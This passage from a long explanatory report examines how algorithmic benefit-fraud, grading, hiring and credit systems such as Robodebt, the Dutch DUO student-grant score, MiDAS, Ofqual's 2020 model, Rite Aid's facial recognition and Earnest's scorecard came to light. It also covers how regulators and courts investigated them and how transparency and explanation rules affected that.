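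Officials have faced milder consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One, the Human Services manager, had misled officials preparing the cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission referred neither to prosecutors, because key admissions in its investigation can't be used as evidence in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. They included Scott Morrison, who was the minister for social services in 2015 and later became prime minister.

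### Eleven years of a three-factor score

The Dutch student-grant score was about as simple as Robodebt but took far longer to expose. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and some claimed it while still living at home. After press reports of this in 2009, the education ministry and DUO ran pilots, and in 2012 they introduced a risk score from 0 to 180. The score depended on four types of education, five age bands and eight bands of distance from the parents' address, so the whole rule had only 160 possible combinations and would have fitted on a page.

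A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. DUO's staff then reviewed files by hand and chose whom to visit. For example, they usually left out students who lived in shared student houses. Inspectors went to the chosen addresses to check whether the students lived there.

PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), an investigation for the ministry, uses about 3,500 documents and 52 interviews to trace what officials knew. In February 2010, while they were still designing the checks, officials knew that the criteria mostly picked out vocational students whose surnames did not sound Dutch. A handover document from that June included a sentence saying that misuse seemed more common among minority groups, such as students of Moroccan descent. The sentence was gone from the version for the next meeting, three weeks later, and the ministry's progress reports to parliament left the matter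 out.

In 2013 the team running the checks noted "a certain bias" in the reports of outside inspectors. The team later made its enforcement less strict but did not change the score. In two cases, lawyers challenged how DUO selected students, but courts rejected the argument in December 2013 and March 2014. Objections to the checks were among the ministry's five most common kinds of objection from 2013 to 2015, but students had to file them on paper, so anyone looking for patterns had to go through the files by hand.

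In 2017, as the childcare-benefits scandal began to emerge, the ministry asked whether DUO also used origin or ethnicity in its risk models. Officials understood the rule but missed its effect. They found the three factors "objective", confirmed that nobody used surnames or descent, and concluded that there could be no discrimination. Later inventories of risk models missed the score because they too checked only for data on origin. In 2022 DUO itself suggested that an outside party investigate possible bias, but PwC found no sign that anybody did.

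A very opaque model might have done better in 2017, because officials who couldn't reassure themselves by reading the inputs would have had more reason to test the outputs. That is speculation, but a rule that looks harmless when read does give officials less reason to test it.

DUO also had evidence that the checks worked badly. It visited random samples of students in 2014 and 2017 to estimate how common misuse was. Staff saw that misuse was rarer in the random samples than among students the score had picked, and took this as proof of success. When PwC later analysed the samples, it found that the first stage of selection had missed 74% of the students misusing the grant. Over the whole period, 69% of the students DUO selected for further investigation had done nothing wrong.

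Journalists eventually checked DUO's fraud accusations for bias, which DUO had not done. The Higher Education Press Agency received a grant for the investigation in 2022 and published the results with the broadcaster NOS and the investigative outlet Investico in June 2023. DutchNews' *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes* (2024) reports that the journalists asked 32 lawyers about 376 cases. In 367 of them the student had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation. Lawyers' clients aren't a random sample of the people DUO accused, so this did not prove discrimination, but the imbalance was too large to dismiss. The journalists didn't need the system's code to find it, because they could add up cases that the 32 lawyers had been handling separately.

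Official oversight started after the press had done the hardest investigative work. The minister halted the score almost immediately and commissioned PwC, and DUO hired Algorithm Audit. DutchNews' *Privacy watchdog investigates alleged student finance body bias* (2023) reports that the privacy regulator also opened an investigation.

### What the audits added

Algorithm Audit's first report, which went to parliament in March 2024, called the profile "effective and simple". It did not reach a conclusion about discrimination because Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had not yet supplied figures on students' migration backgrounds. With those figures, which arrived in May, Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* examined each stage for bias and found it in both the score and the manual selection.

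Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that students of non-European descent received more visits even when the score rated them low-risk, so the score can't fully explain the difference. PwC used neighbourhoods as a stand-in for origin and looked at students who had done nothing wrong but whose files staff were examining. In areas with many residents of migrant background, staff sent inspectors to 86% of these students, compared with 63% elsewhere, a gap that an audit of the software alone would have missed.

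Holstege and colleagues later used DUO's data to test a method for auditors who lack data on ethnicity. Their program starts with all students in one group and keeps splitting the group in which the high-risk labels vary most. It produced three groups for 2014. Students in the worst-affected group were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. DUO had labelled 50% of them high-risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. In the least affected group, made up entirely of university students, the figures were 3% and 10%.

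The method is less independent than it sounds, because the program formed its groups from the same three factors that determined the labels, so it was almost bound to find a group with many high-risk students. The link with migration background still came from Statistics Netherlands. But an auditor with only the three groups would at least have known which students to ask about. The missing fact was also public, since Statistics Netherlands had reported in 2020 that students from Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch families who moved out tended to live much closer to their parents.

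In October 2024 a court threw out DUO's evidence in one student's case because it came from discriminatory selection, as the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* explains. In November the privacy regulator concluded that the processing was discriminatory and therefore unlawful. It found no objective justification for the risk factors, according to DataGuidance, a legal news service. That month, the government decided to reverse every penalty resulting from the score.

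In April 2026 the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2026) accepted liability for further damage. It plans to offer €500 to students who received only a visit and €2,000 plus interest to those who also had a penalty. Some of the second group were living at home, but the ministry will pay them as well because it obtained the evidence against them unlawfully. It expects to spend €80 million on this compensation, about half on administration, and to finish in 2030.

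Published counts of the students involved look inconsistent, mostly because they measure different stages:

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 350,000 | Students who received a score, 2012–2023 | Holstege and colleagues |
| 298,882 | Grant recipients in 2014 and 2019, the two years in the later audit | Holstege and colleagues |
| 248,649 | Grant recipients in 2014 alone | Holstege and colleagues |
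| Almost 27,000 | Students visited, 2012–2023, as reported in March 2024 | DutchNews |
| Nearly 25,000 | Students selected for a visit, 2012–2023 | Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science |
| About 22,000 | Students visited, 2012–2023 (12,000 without a penalty and 10,000 with one) | Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science |
| About 21,500 | Students selected and checked, 2013–2022 | DataGuidance |
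| Up to 4,000 | Additional students visited in the pilots, 2009–2012 | Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science |

Only the press figure of almost 27,000 is hard to reconcile with the rest. It may include pilot or random-sample visits. The ministry's count is probably better, since the ministry has to use it to pay people. The audit's stated coverage of "more than 250,000 students" matches the two years combined.

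In June 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, an official advisory body, recommended that the government stop all data-driven profiling in public services. Cursor's *State Commission* reports that the commission prefers random checks, or checks on everybody, because they are fairer and easier to explain. Random checks find fewer cheats per visit, as DUO's own samples suggest, but they also reveal what a profile misses, as they did at the employee-insurance agency UWV.

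### A model, a law and a suspicious tax authority

The student-grant score went unnoticed throughout the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents. Much of the damage came from a harsh reading of the law and from officials' own suspicions, though people often blame the discriminatory algorithm that the tax authority also had.

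Parents received childcare benefits in advance and had to pay a share of the costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their whole share, the tax authority often reclaimed the entire year's benefit. For example, an invented family has costs of €12,000, of which the state pays 90%, or €10,800. The parents should pay €1,200 but can prove only €700. Under a proportional rule, the authority would accept costs of €11,500, reduce the benefit to €10,350 and reclaim €450. Under the all-or-nothing reading of the law, the family would owe the full €10,800. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019.

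Manual practice made this worse. Teams looking for organised fraud treated every customer of a suspected childminding agency as a suspect. In 2014 they stopped payments to a few hundred families, many with a migration background, who used one agency in Eindhoven. Officials also labelled some parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans.

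From 2013, a model trained on past examples also scored applications for their risk of being wrong, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that staff got no explanation of why the model had given a high score. A high score did not create a debt by itself, but it brought a family to the attention of an official who might then apply the all-or-nothing rule. It is hard to tell how many of the ruined families the model selected, but the Eindhoven parents whose case opened up the scandal came under suspicion because of their childcare agency.

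The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began contesting the decisions in 2014. In March 2017 a legal adviser inside the tax authority, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had treated the parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman publicly criticised the authority that August. Two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws then uncovered the wider scandal. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice.

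The privacy regulator published its main report on the use of nationality data in July 2020, well after the parents' story had become national news. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its handling of nationality data, including in the model, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The most technically opaque component was among the last to receive scrutiny, and it received it because the system around it had already become a scandal. The case therefore gives little support to the claim that opacity attracts oversight.

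### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported and treated differences as possible fraud. In some cases it spread a worker's earnings evenly across the weeks of a quarter, the same mistake Australia made two years later.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using after finding a job. If no answer came within ten days, MiDAS could find the person guilty of fraud without human review. The claimant then had to repay the alleged overpayment, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest, so someone who had supposedly received $3,000 too much owed $15,000 before interest. The agency could take this money from wages and tax refunds, which was how some people first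 learned about the accusation.

The software mostly followed fixed rules, but claimants could not see them, and the notices rarely explained what the person had done wrong. Lawyers at a University of Michigan clinic and the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit non-profit, noticed that many clients faced nearly identical, baseless findings. A group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year.

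When the state reviewed the decisions, it found that about 85% of the 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were about 44% of another 22,589 findings in which a person had played some part. The error rate was very high even with human involvement. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap between their error rates doesn't measure how much the human reviewers contributed.

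Compensation took much longer than the correction. The agency argued that claimants had sued too late and then that they could not seek damages at all. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022. The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, nine years after some of the false accusations.

### Four days in August 2020

The British system failed in public. Summer exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, so schools in England sent the exams regulator, Ofqual, a predicted grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. Ofqual worried that teachers' predictions would be too generous, so for larger groups it ignored them and calculated how many of each grade the school should get. It based this calculation on the school's results in previous years, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams.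 It then assigned the grades in rank order.

Suppose 10% of a school's chemistry students had usually received an A, and this year's class of 20 had similar earlier results. Only the top two students would get As, however good the third was. Ofqual relied mainly on the teachers' grades for very small groups, because it had too little history to use. This helped private schools, which teach more small classes.

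Ofqual had consulted on its approach in the spring and published a 319-page technical report on 13 August, the day students received their A-level results. Almost 40% of grades were lower than teachers' predictions. Students and reporters were comparing cases by the end of the morning, and protests followed within days. Scotland had abandoned a similar approach on 11 August. On 17 August the English authorities gave in and let students keep their teacher's grade if it was higher.

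Members of parliament had already raised concerns about fairness in July, and the Royal Statistical Society had offered expert help but objected to the confidentiality terms. Few of the protesters could have explained the model, but they didn't need to, because each student had a grade and a reason to think it was wrong, and could see that a school's past results had influenced it.

The speed of the reversal doesn't prove that the protesters were right about accuracy, because nobody knows what the students would have scored in exams that never took place. Teachers' predictions tend to be generous, and after the reversal the share of A-level grades at A or above rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before. Ofqual's national totals had looked reasonable, and the unfairness was obvious only to individuals. At DUO, each home visit could look reasonable, so the unfairness appeared only when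 someone compared groups.

### What explains the delays

How long a failure took to come to light depended largely on how visible the harm was. A student who loses an expected university place notices immediately, and a person with an invented debt usually suspects a mistake. Unequal selection is harder to notice. A Moroccan-Dutch student whom DUO visited had no way of knowing how rarely inspectors visited other students, and even the lawyers could see only their own clients' cases.

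Harm also seems to come to light sooner when it reaches many people at once, because they can compare notes more easily. England issued hundreds of thousands of grades in one morning. Robodebt produced about 20,000 letters a week at its height, MiDAS about 1,800 fully automated fraud findings a month, and DUO only about 160 home visits a month. The faster a system harmed people, the sooner outsiders caught it. The Eindhoven parents fit the pattern on a small scale, since they shared an agency and the tax authority stopped their benefits at the same time. But with only five cases, some measure was likely to match the order of detection by chance. DUO's harm was also the least visible, so the effects of speed and visibility can't be separated here.

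The number of victims is a weaker explanation. Robodebt affected many times more people than MiDAS, yet Australia took about three years to stop after the fault became public, while Michigan took a few months. The victims' power probably matters more. Most of the people in the four benefit cases were poor, young or out of work, and officials had accused many of them of cheating, which made them less sympathetic. The exam students came from every constituency and had parents who voted. But private schools, whose parents presumably had the most influence, did comparatively well under Ofqual's model, so the reversal wasn't simply the powerful protecting themselves.

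Legal help was important wherever the victims were poor. Lawyers found the pattern in Michigan and Eindhoven, and legal aid brought the Australian test cases. But legal help was not enough. Dutch lawyers had represented hundreds of accused students without discovering the score's effect, and the two who challenged the selection method lost. They might have won with the evidence journalists later collected. A lawyer's duty is to the client, and a client who gets the grant back has little reason to pay for a study of other students' cases.

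Institutional denial best explains the delay after exposure. Australian and Dutch officials carried on despite internal legal warnings. DUO's officials had warnings too, but the ministry stopped the score almost immediately once it became news. The childcare scandal had recently brought down a government, which plausibly made denial look more dangerous than admitting a mistake. Denial is not inevitable, since Rotterdam suspended its welfare model before journalists obtained it.

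How quickly these failures came to light depended little on complexity. Ofqual's method was harder to follow than averaging or DUO's three factors, yet it lasted only four days. Secrecy is a more plausible explanation for the delays. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which recommends banning risk profiling in areas such as social security, argues that a widespread lack of transparency leaves people powerless to challenge it. DUO's students were in that position. If DUO had published its factors in 2012, someone who knew where Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch students tended to live might have raised the alarm years earlier, although the officials who read the same factors in 2017 did not.

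Technical secrecy explains Robodebt less well. Critics understood the calculation by the end of 2016 and the government ignored them, so publishing the source code would have changed very little. Keeping the 2014 legal advice secret protected the scheme, and publishing it might have stopped the scheme before it started.

Simple rules caused most of the harm in these five cases, but five scandals are too few to tell whether such rules are more likely to fail or more likely to be exposed. Larger collections, such as a sample of 61 cancelled systems, offer better evidence on that question. The table shows how long each practice ran before it was publicly exposed, and how long the authorities then took to stop it.

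| Case | How it worked | What was secret | Who noticed first | Time to exposure | What made authorities act, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Spread yearly income evenly over fortnights | Legal advice against averaging | Government lawyers in 2014, then recipients and advocates | About 18 months | Test cases and the Solicitor-General's advice, after nearly 3 years |
| Dutch student-grant score | Scored three factors, then staff chose whom to visit | The risk profile and the early warnings | Officials in 2010, then journalists | 11 years | Press reports, almost at once |
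| Dutch childcare benefits | All-or-nothing repayment, group suspicion and a trained risk model | The model, internal legal advice and case files | The Eindhoven parents and their lawyer | About 3 years | Ombudsman, press, parliament and a change in case law, after about 2 years |
| MiDAS | Treated mismatched records and unanswered questions as fraud | The rules and the grounds for each accusation | Claimants and legal clinics | About 18 months | A federal lawsuit and publicity, within months |
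| England's exam grades | Fitted ranked students to their school's past results | Little, though the full report came out on results day | Students and teachers | Hours | Protests and Scotland's reversal, after 4 days |

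## What regulators investigate and penalise

Freedom-of-information laws rarely cover private companies, so outsiders usually know less about a lender's or employer's software than about a public agency's. Regulators can make up for this by demanding records, questioning staff and imposing penalties. It is hard to tell from published cases whether regulators use these powers more on opaque systems, because inquiries that end without action often stay private. But the cases show what investigators had to prove and whether complicated software made that harder.

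| Case | How the system worked | What opened the case | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup (US, 2023) | Fixed age limits | A rejected applicant | Two applications that differed only in date of birth | $365,000 for age discrimination |
| Apple Card (US, 2021) | A bank's credit model, not published | Complaints on social media | Records, interviews and data on about 400,000 applicants | No unlawful discrimination found |
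| Foodinho and Deliveroo (Italy, 2021) | Scores for couriers and automatic allocation of work | Inspections by the regulator | Company documents and the software in use | Fines of €2.6 million and €2.5 million |
| Rite Aid (US, 2023) | Facial recognition from two vendors | Probably a press investigation | Alert logs, contracts and internal slides | Five-year ban on the technology |
| Earnest (US, 2025) | A hand-weighted scorecard, later models and automatic refusals | Unclear | Policies, staff messages and results by race | $2.5 million |

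### An age limit and a facial-recognition system

iTutorGroup, which taught English online, had the simplest system in the table. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) alleged that its hiring software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. K-12 Dive reports that the company rejected one applicant immediately, then offered her an interview when she reapplied about a day later with the same details and a more recent date of birth. She had run a paired test without any legal powers or technical skill.

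Her test worked because the rule depended only on her age. If a trained model had weighed her age alongside dozens of other details, changing her date of birth might have raised her score without getting her an interview, and she would have learned nothing. Crude rules are easier for the people they harm to detect, at least when the rejection comes fast enough to look suspicious.

According to EEOC (2025), the settlement money goes to applicants whom the software rejected because of their age. There were about 200, so each would get roughly $1,800 on average. iTutorGroup denied the allegations. Seyfarth, a law firm, notes that several news reports called this an AI case. Akin, another law firm, acknowledges in *EEOC Settles Over Recruiting Software in Possible First Ever AI-Related Case* that it is unclear what AI, if any, the company used. The AI label probably brought the two age limits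 more publicity, but it can't explain the investigation, which came first.

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used a far more opaque system. Its software compared customers' faces, captured on camera, with a watchlist of suspected shoplifters and alerted staff to matches. Modern facial recognition generally relies on neural networks, and nobody can explain in ordinary terms why a network treats two faces as alike. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, built its case against Rite Aid without such an explanation.

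In its complaint, the FTC (2023) counted more than 5,000 alerts over about eight months in stores more than 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the watchlist. One entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, across more than 130 stores. Another, added by a Bronx store, produced nearly 5% of all alerts for a time, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. A shoplifter is unlikely to visit New York and California on the same day, so investigators could use little more than store addresses to show that many alerts were wrong.

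The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had never tested the software's accuracy, before or after installing it. One vendor's contract disclaimed any guarantee of accuracy. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". Staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts, so the company could not have calculated an error rate. Most outside researchers could not assess the software's accuracy without this data, but a regulator can treat the failure to collect it as a breach in itself.

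Employees at one Rite Aid store stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Customers complained about such incidents, but the company did not tell them about the technology and instructed staff not to reveal it to customers or the media. Reuters exposed the programme in July 2020, which probably prompted the investigation.

FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* describes a five-year ban on the company's use of facial recognition for security and a requirement to put safeguards on similar systems. According to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, Rite Aid replied that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating. The company had also filed for bankruptcy by the time of the order. The order was therefore mainly a warning to other retailers.

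### Apple Card and the Italian couriers

In November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a software entrepreneur, complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, and that Apple's staff could not tell them why. Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions for the card, which was about three months old. American Banker's *Goldman didn’t discriminate with Apple Card, N.Y. regulator says* reports that New York's Department of Financial Services announced an inquiry after the tweet went viral. This is the best example in the table of opacity attracting a regulator, although Hansson's large audience also helped.

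Crowdfund Insider's *New York State Department of Financial Services Determines Apple, Goldman Sachs Did* (2021) reports that the department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and applicants, and analysed the data behind about 400,000 applications. According to FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*, the department looked for both intentional discrimination and unequal results, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had comparable outcomes.

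That finding rests on a comparison of people with equivalent characteristics, so it would hold even if women got lower limits on average because they had lower incomes or shorter credit histories. Linda Lacewell, the head of the department, said that unequal access to credit persisted and that the laws against lending discrimination needed strengthening.

Banking Dive reports that the department criticised the card's customer service and a perceived lack of transparency. During the inquiry, the companies dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms. The complaint led to a big investigation and a better appeals process but no penalty, because failing to satisfy a puzzled customer was not in itself unlawful discrimination.

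In Italy, poor explanations led to penalties. The data-protection authority, the Garante, inspected two delivery companies in 2019 and fined both in 2021. They were Deliveroo and Foodinho, which runs Glovo's Italian service. The Garante found that neither company had properly told couriers how its software scored them and allocated work. It also found that Foodinho had no adequate procedure for couriers to reach a human reviewer or contest a decision, including one that cut them off from work.

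Foodinho's score combined a few factors, such as customer feedback and the number of orders delivered, so the company could have explained it in a paragraph. The score was opaque because Foodinho didn't disclose how it worked, and the breach would have been much the same if the score had come from a neural network. Part of each fine was for ordinary data-protection faults, such as keeping personal data for too long.

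The Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million in November 2024. It had opened that investigation after a courier died in a road accident while working in Florence and his account received an automatic message saying the company had deactivated it. People could see that something was wrong without understanding the software. The Garante again found problems with automated decisions more than three years after the first fine, which had evidently not fixed them.

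### A student lender's scorecard

Earnest, an American student-loan company, settled with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in July 2025. The office's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), attributes the unlawful practices partly to "AI use". But the agreement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, defines an AI model as any algorithmic program or tool that Earnest used for automated decisions in underwriting. That definition is much broader than the EU's, and it covers Earnest's first refinancing model, a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen by hand.

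One of those variables was the average loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. Another rule automatically refused applicants without at least a green card, before anyone assessed whether they could repay.

The state said human discretion made things worse. Until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the model's recommendations, even though written policy required approval from a senior officer or committee. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to balance them, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. Earnest later designed a model at least partly to reproduce these decisions. An auditor who looked only at the newer model would have had trouble tracing its pattern to years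 of undocumented human judgement.

The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects. Earnest denies all the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models every year and keep an inventory of them. According to the agreement, Earnest removed the college variable from its refinancing model in September 2017 and stopped using the immigration rule in June 2023, although the announcement presents both changes as results of the settlement. The settlement may stop Earnest from bringing them back, but it came nearly eight years after Earnest removed the variable.

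### What was easiest to prove

The decision rules these American regulators singled out as discriminatory were all written by people: iTutorGroup's age limits, and Earnest's college variable and immigration rule. In the Rite Aid case, which involved much more complex software, the FTC concentrated on what the company had failed to do, such as testing the software, training staff and recording mistakes. This fits the suspicion that regulators mostly penalise what they can prove without examining how the model works internally.

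Regulators could fine a company that has a fair model but no paperwork, and not penalise one that has a biased model but good records. Caputo describes the same danger in administrative law.

These failures also let faults in the systems go unnoticed. Comparing a week of alerts with a map would have shown Rite Aid that its software was matching the wrong people. A test for unequal effects might have revealed the problem with Earnest's college variable years earlier.

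Settlements also exaggerate the pattern. A regulator seeking a settlement will lead with the allegations that are easiest to prove, and if the company settles, no court tests the harder ones. The table's five examples, picked to cover a range of technologies, can't establish what regulators usually do.

The same record can also be read as showing that opacity is itself the breach, because American law requires lenders to give people specific reasons for refusing them credit. But Earnest's fault was clerical, and a better drop-down menu would have fixed it. Employees chose the reasons from a menu that, at various times, left out some of the educational factors the company's models used. When the right reason was missing, they picked a different one.

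Earnest later introduced a model to generate the reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce one. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had decided. A lender in that position can break the law even if the refusal was justified, and the regulator only has to ask for the reason. Technical opacity makes a system easier to penalise under such a law, if someone enforces it.

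### Reasons for refusing credit

The clearest official statement of this principle came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending. In its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit even when their models are too complex for them to identify those reasons, and that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence.

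A lender must name the main factors that counted against an applicant, and saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor mattered. "Age of automobile" would be an acceptable reason if the model really used it, even if the applicant could not see its relevance.

The factors are easy to name for a points table because anyone can see where the applicant lost points. For a large neural network, lenders may use a separate method to estimate which inputs mattered most. The CFPB warned that such methods only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models. In effect, a lender could use a complex model only if it could check its explanations.

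The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, together with a follow-up about lenders that misuse standard forms when giving reasons. They were among 67 documents that the bureau withdrew, and NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, notes that the bureau did not question the content of any of them in its notice. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* adds that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

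The duty still applies because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. Massachusetts relied on both when it challenged Earnest's refusal letters, two months after the CFPB withdrew the circular. A lender with a black-box model therefore still has the same legal problem, but the CFPB is less likely to pursue it.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

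European law reached a similar position through two disputes over credit scores. The first began when a German lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a large credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets (CJEU, 2023). It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

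This left a gap in the law, because the lender that made the decision could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, claimed not to have decided anything. The EU's Court of Justice closed the gap by treating the score as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The German court had found that a bank would refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

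The woman complained to the data-protection commissioner in the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020 because it was not established that SCHUFA had broken the relevant German rules. The secret score did attract a legal challenge, but only because she then sued the commissioner.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract. Dun & Bradstreet, the credit agency, told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", and its information showed that her credit was very good. The assessment behind the refusal had evidently reached the opposite conclusion.

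An Austrian court had already ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly, and the decision became final. But the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had provided nothing further since.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the complexity of a calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. The company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The court suggested that a company could say how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that paying off one old debt would have raised the score above the limit.

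A company can produce that kind of explanation for a neural network by changing an input and running the model again, so the ruling does not force anyone to use a simpler model. But the explanation covers only one decision about one customer and does not show how the model treats different groups. The company may also choose to report a change that makes the model look reasonable. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring*, ask whether the ruling improves transparency.

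An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving the woman enough material to check the explanation, including the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Handing over other people's scores would raise privacy problems. The Court of Justice's solution is to let a regulator or court see disputed material first, but this only works if that body has someone who can tell whether the explanation is true.

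SCHUFA's case went back to Germany. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court found no plausible justification for refusing a detailed explanation, partly because SCHUFA had announced a fully transparent score in April 2025. The ruling came more than six years after the woman's complaint.

SCHUFA's new score uses twelve published criteria in place of about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal. A person with no record of missed payments or similar problems gets 264 of a possible 999 points for this, and consumers can add up their total themselves. The timing makes it plausible that litigation pushed SCHUFA towards a simpler, more open system, though it may also have had commercial reasons for the change.

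Lenders have been slow to switch to the new score. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that around 25% of the company's industry-score customers have switched. SCHUFA expects about half of all customers to use the new score by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, so rules meant to keep credit models safe are delaying the move to a score that the banks' own customers can understand.

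### Staff, budgets and political priorities

A regulator's ability to prove wrongdoing depends partly on its staff. Massachusetts credits two lawyers, a paralegal and an investigator with the Earnest case. A team of that size can discover that a company never tested its models, but would struggle to rebuild them. New York's financial regulator had a specialist unit to analyse hundreds of thousands of Apple Card applications, so it could determine whether there was discrimination, not just whether the bank had a policy on it. The department that enforces New York City's hiring law had trouble even with published audits.

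Regulators with limited staff therefore tend to pursue missing notices and tests, whatever they think of the model. Limited staffing also makes them depend on complaints, so they are more likely to investigate cases like Apple Card, where customers could compare their credit limits, than a system that gives a whole group worse terms without the group noticing.

Recent efforts to cut back the CFPB's work had little to do with how complex anyone's software was. In April 2025 the bureau's leadership tried to cut its staff from about 1,700 to about 200, but litigation held up the plan. That July, Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding by nearly half. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025) reports that the bureau also dropped enforcement cases already in court.

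For decades, American regulators could challenge a lending practice for its "disparate impact", meaning it disadvantaged a protected group without good enough justification, even if nobody intended it to. The most important change of 2026 came in April, when the CFPB removed this test from Regulation B and declared that the credit-discrimination law does not recognise such claims, as its *12 CFR Part 1002* explains. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau had never taken this position in the law's nearly 50 years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The change took effect on 21 July.

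The change matters more for trained models than for written rules. A federal regulator now has to show that a lender treated people differently because of a trait such as race or sex. A written rule like iTutorGroup's age limits is direct proof of different treatment. A trained model that never receives data on race will rarely provide such proof, because nobody wrote down why it gives weight to a particular neighbourhood or college. Statistical analysis of the results was the regulator's best way to examine such a model without understanding how it works.

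The new rule favours software that discriminates through neutral-looking factors, which includes some very short scorecards as well as many trained models. Anyone could read Earnest's college variable, for example, but its unequal effect appeared only in the results.

States may fill part of the gap. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest settlement as the latest example of state enforcement after the federal retreat. However, Massachusetts based part of its argument about the college variable on the federal credit law, and the CFPB's new reading of that law makes that part harder to repeat. The state can still bring claims under its own consumer-protection law. If federal cases about lending models decline after 2026, the new rule will be a more likely explanation than better models.

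## Working out whether complex systems are examined more often

Regulators' cases and public scandals include only systems that someone examined, so even a long list of them can't show whether overseers examine complex systems more often than simple ones. To find out, a researcher needs the scrutiny rate for each kind of system, which is the share of those in use that someone has examined.

### From a list of cases to a rate

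The table gives an invented example.

| | Simple systems | Complex systems |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 1,000 | 100 |
| Investigated | 20 | 10 |
| Share of all investigations | 67% | 33% |
| Scrutiny rate | 2% | 10% |
| Listed on the official register | 200 | 100 |
| Apparent scrutiny rate, using the register | 10% | 10% |

Simple systems account for two thirds of the investigations, but overseers are five times as likely to investigate any given complex system.

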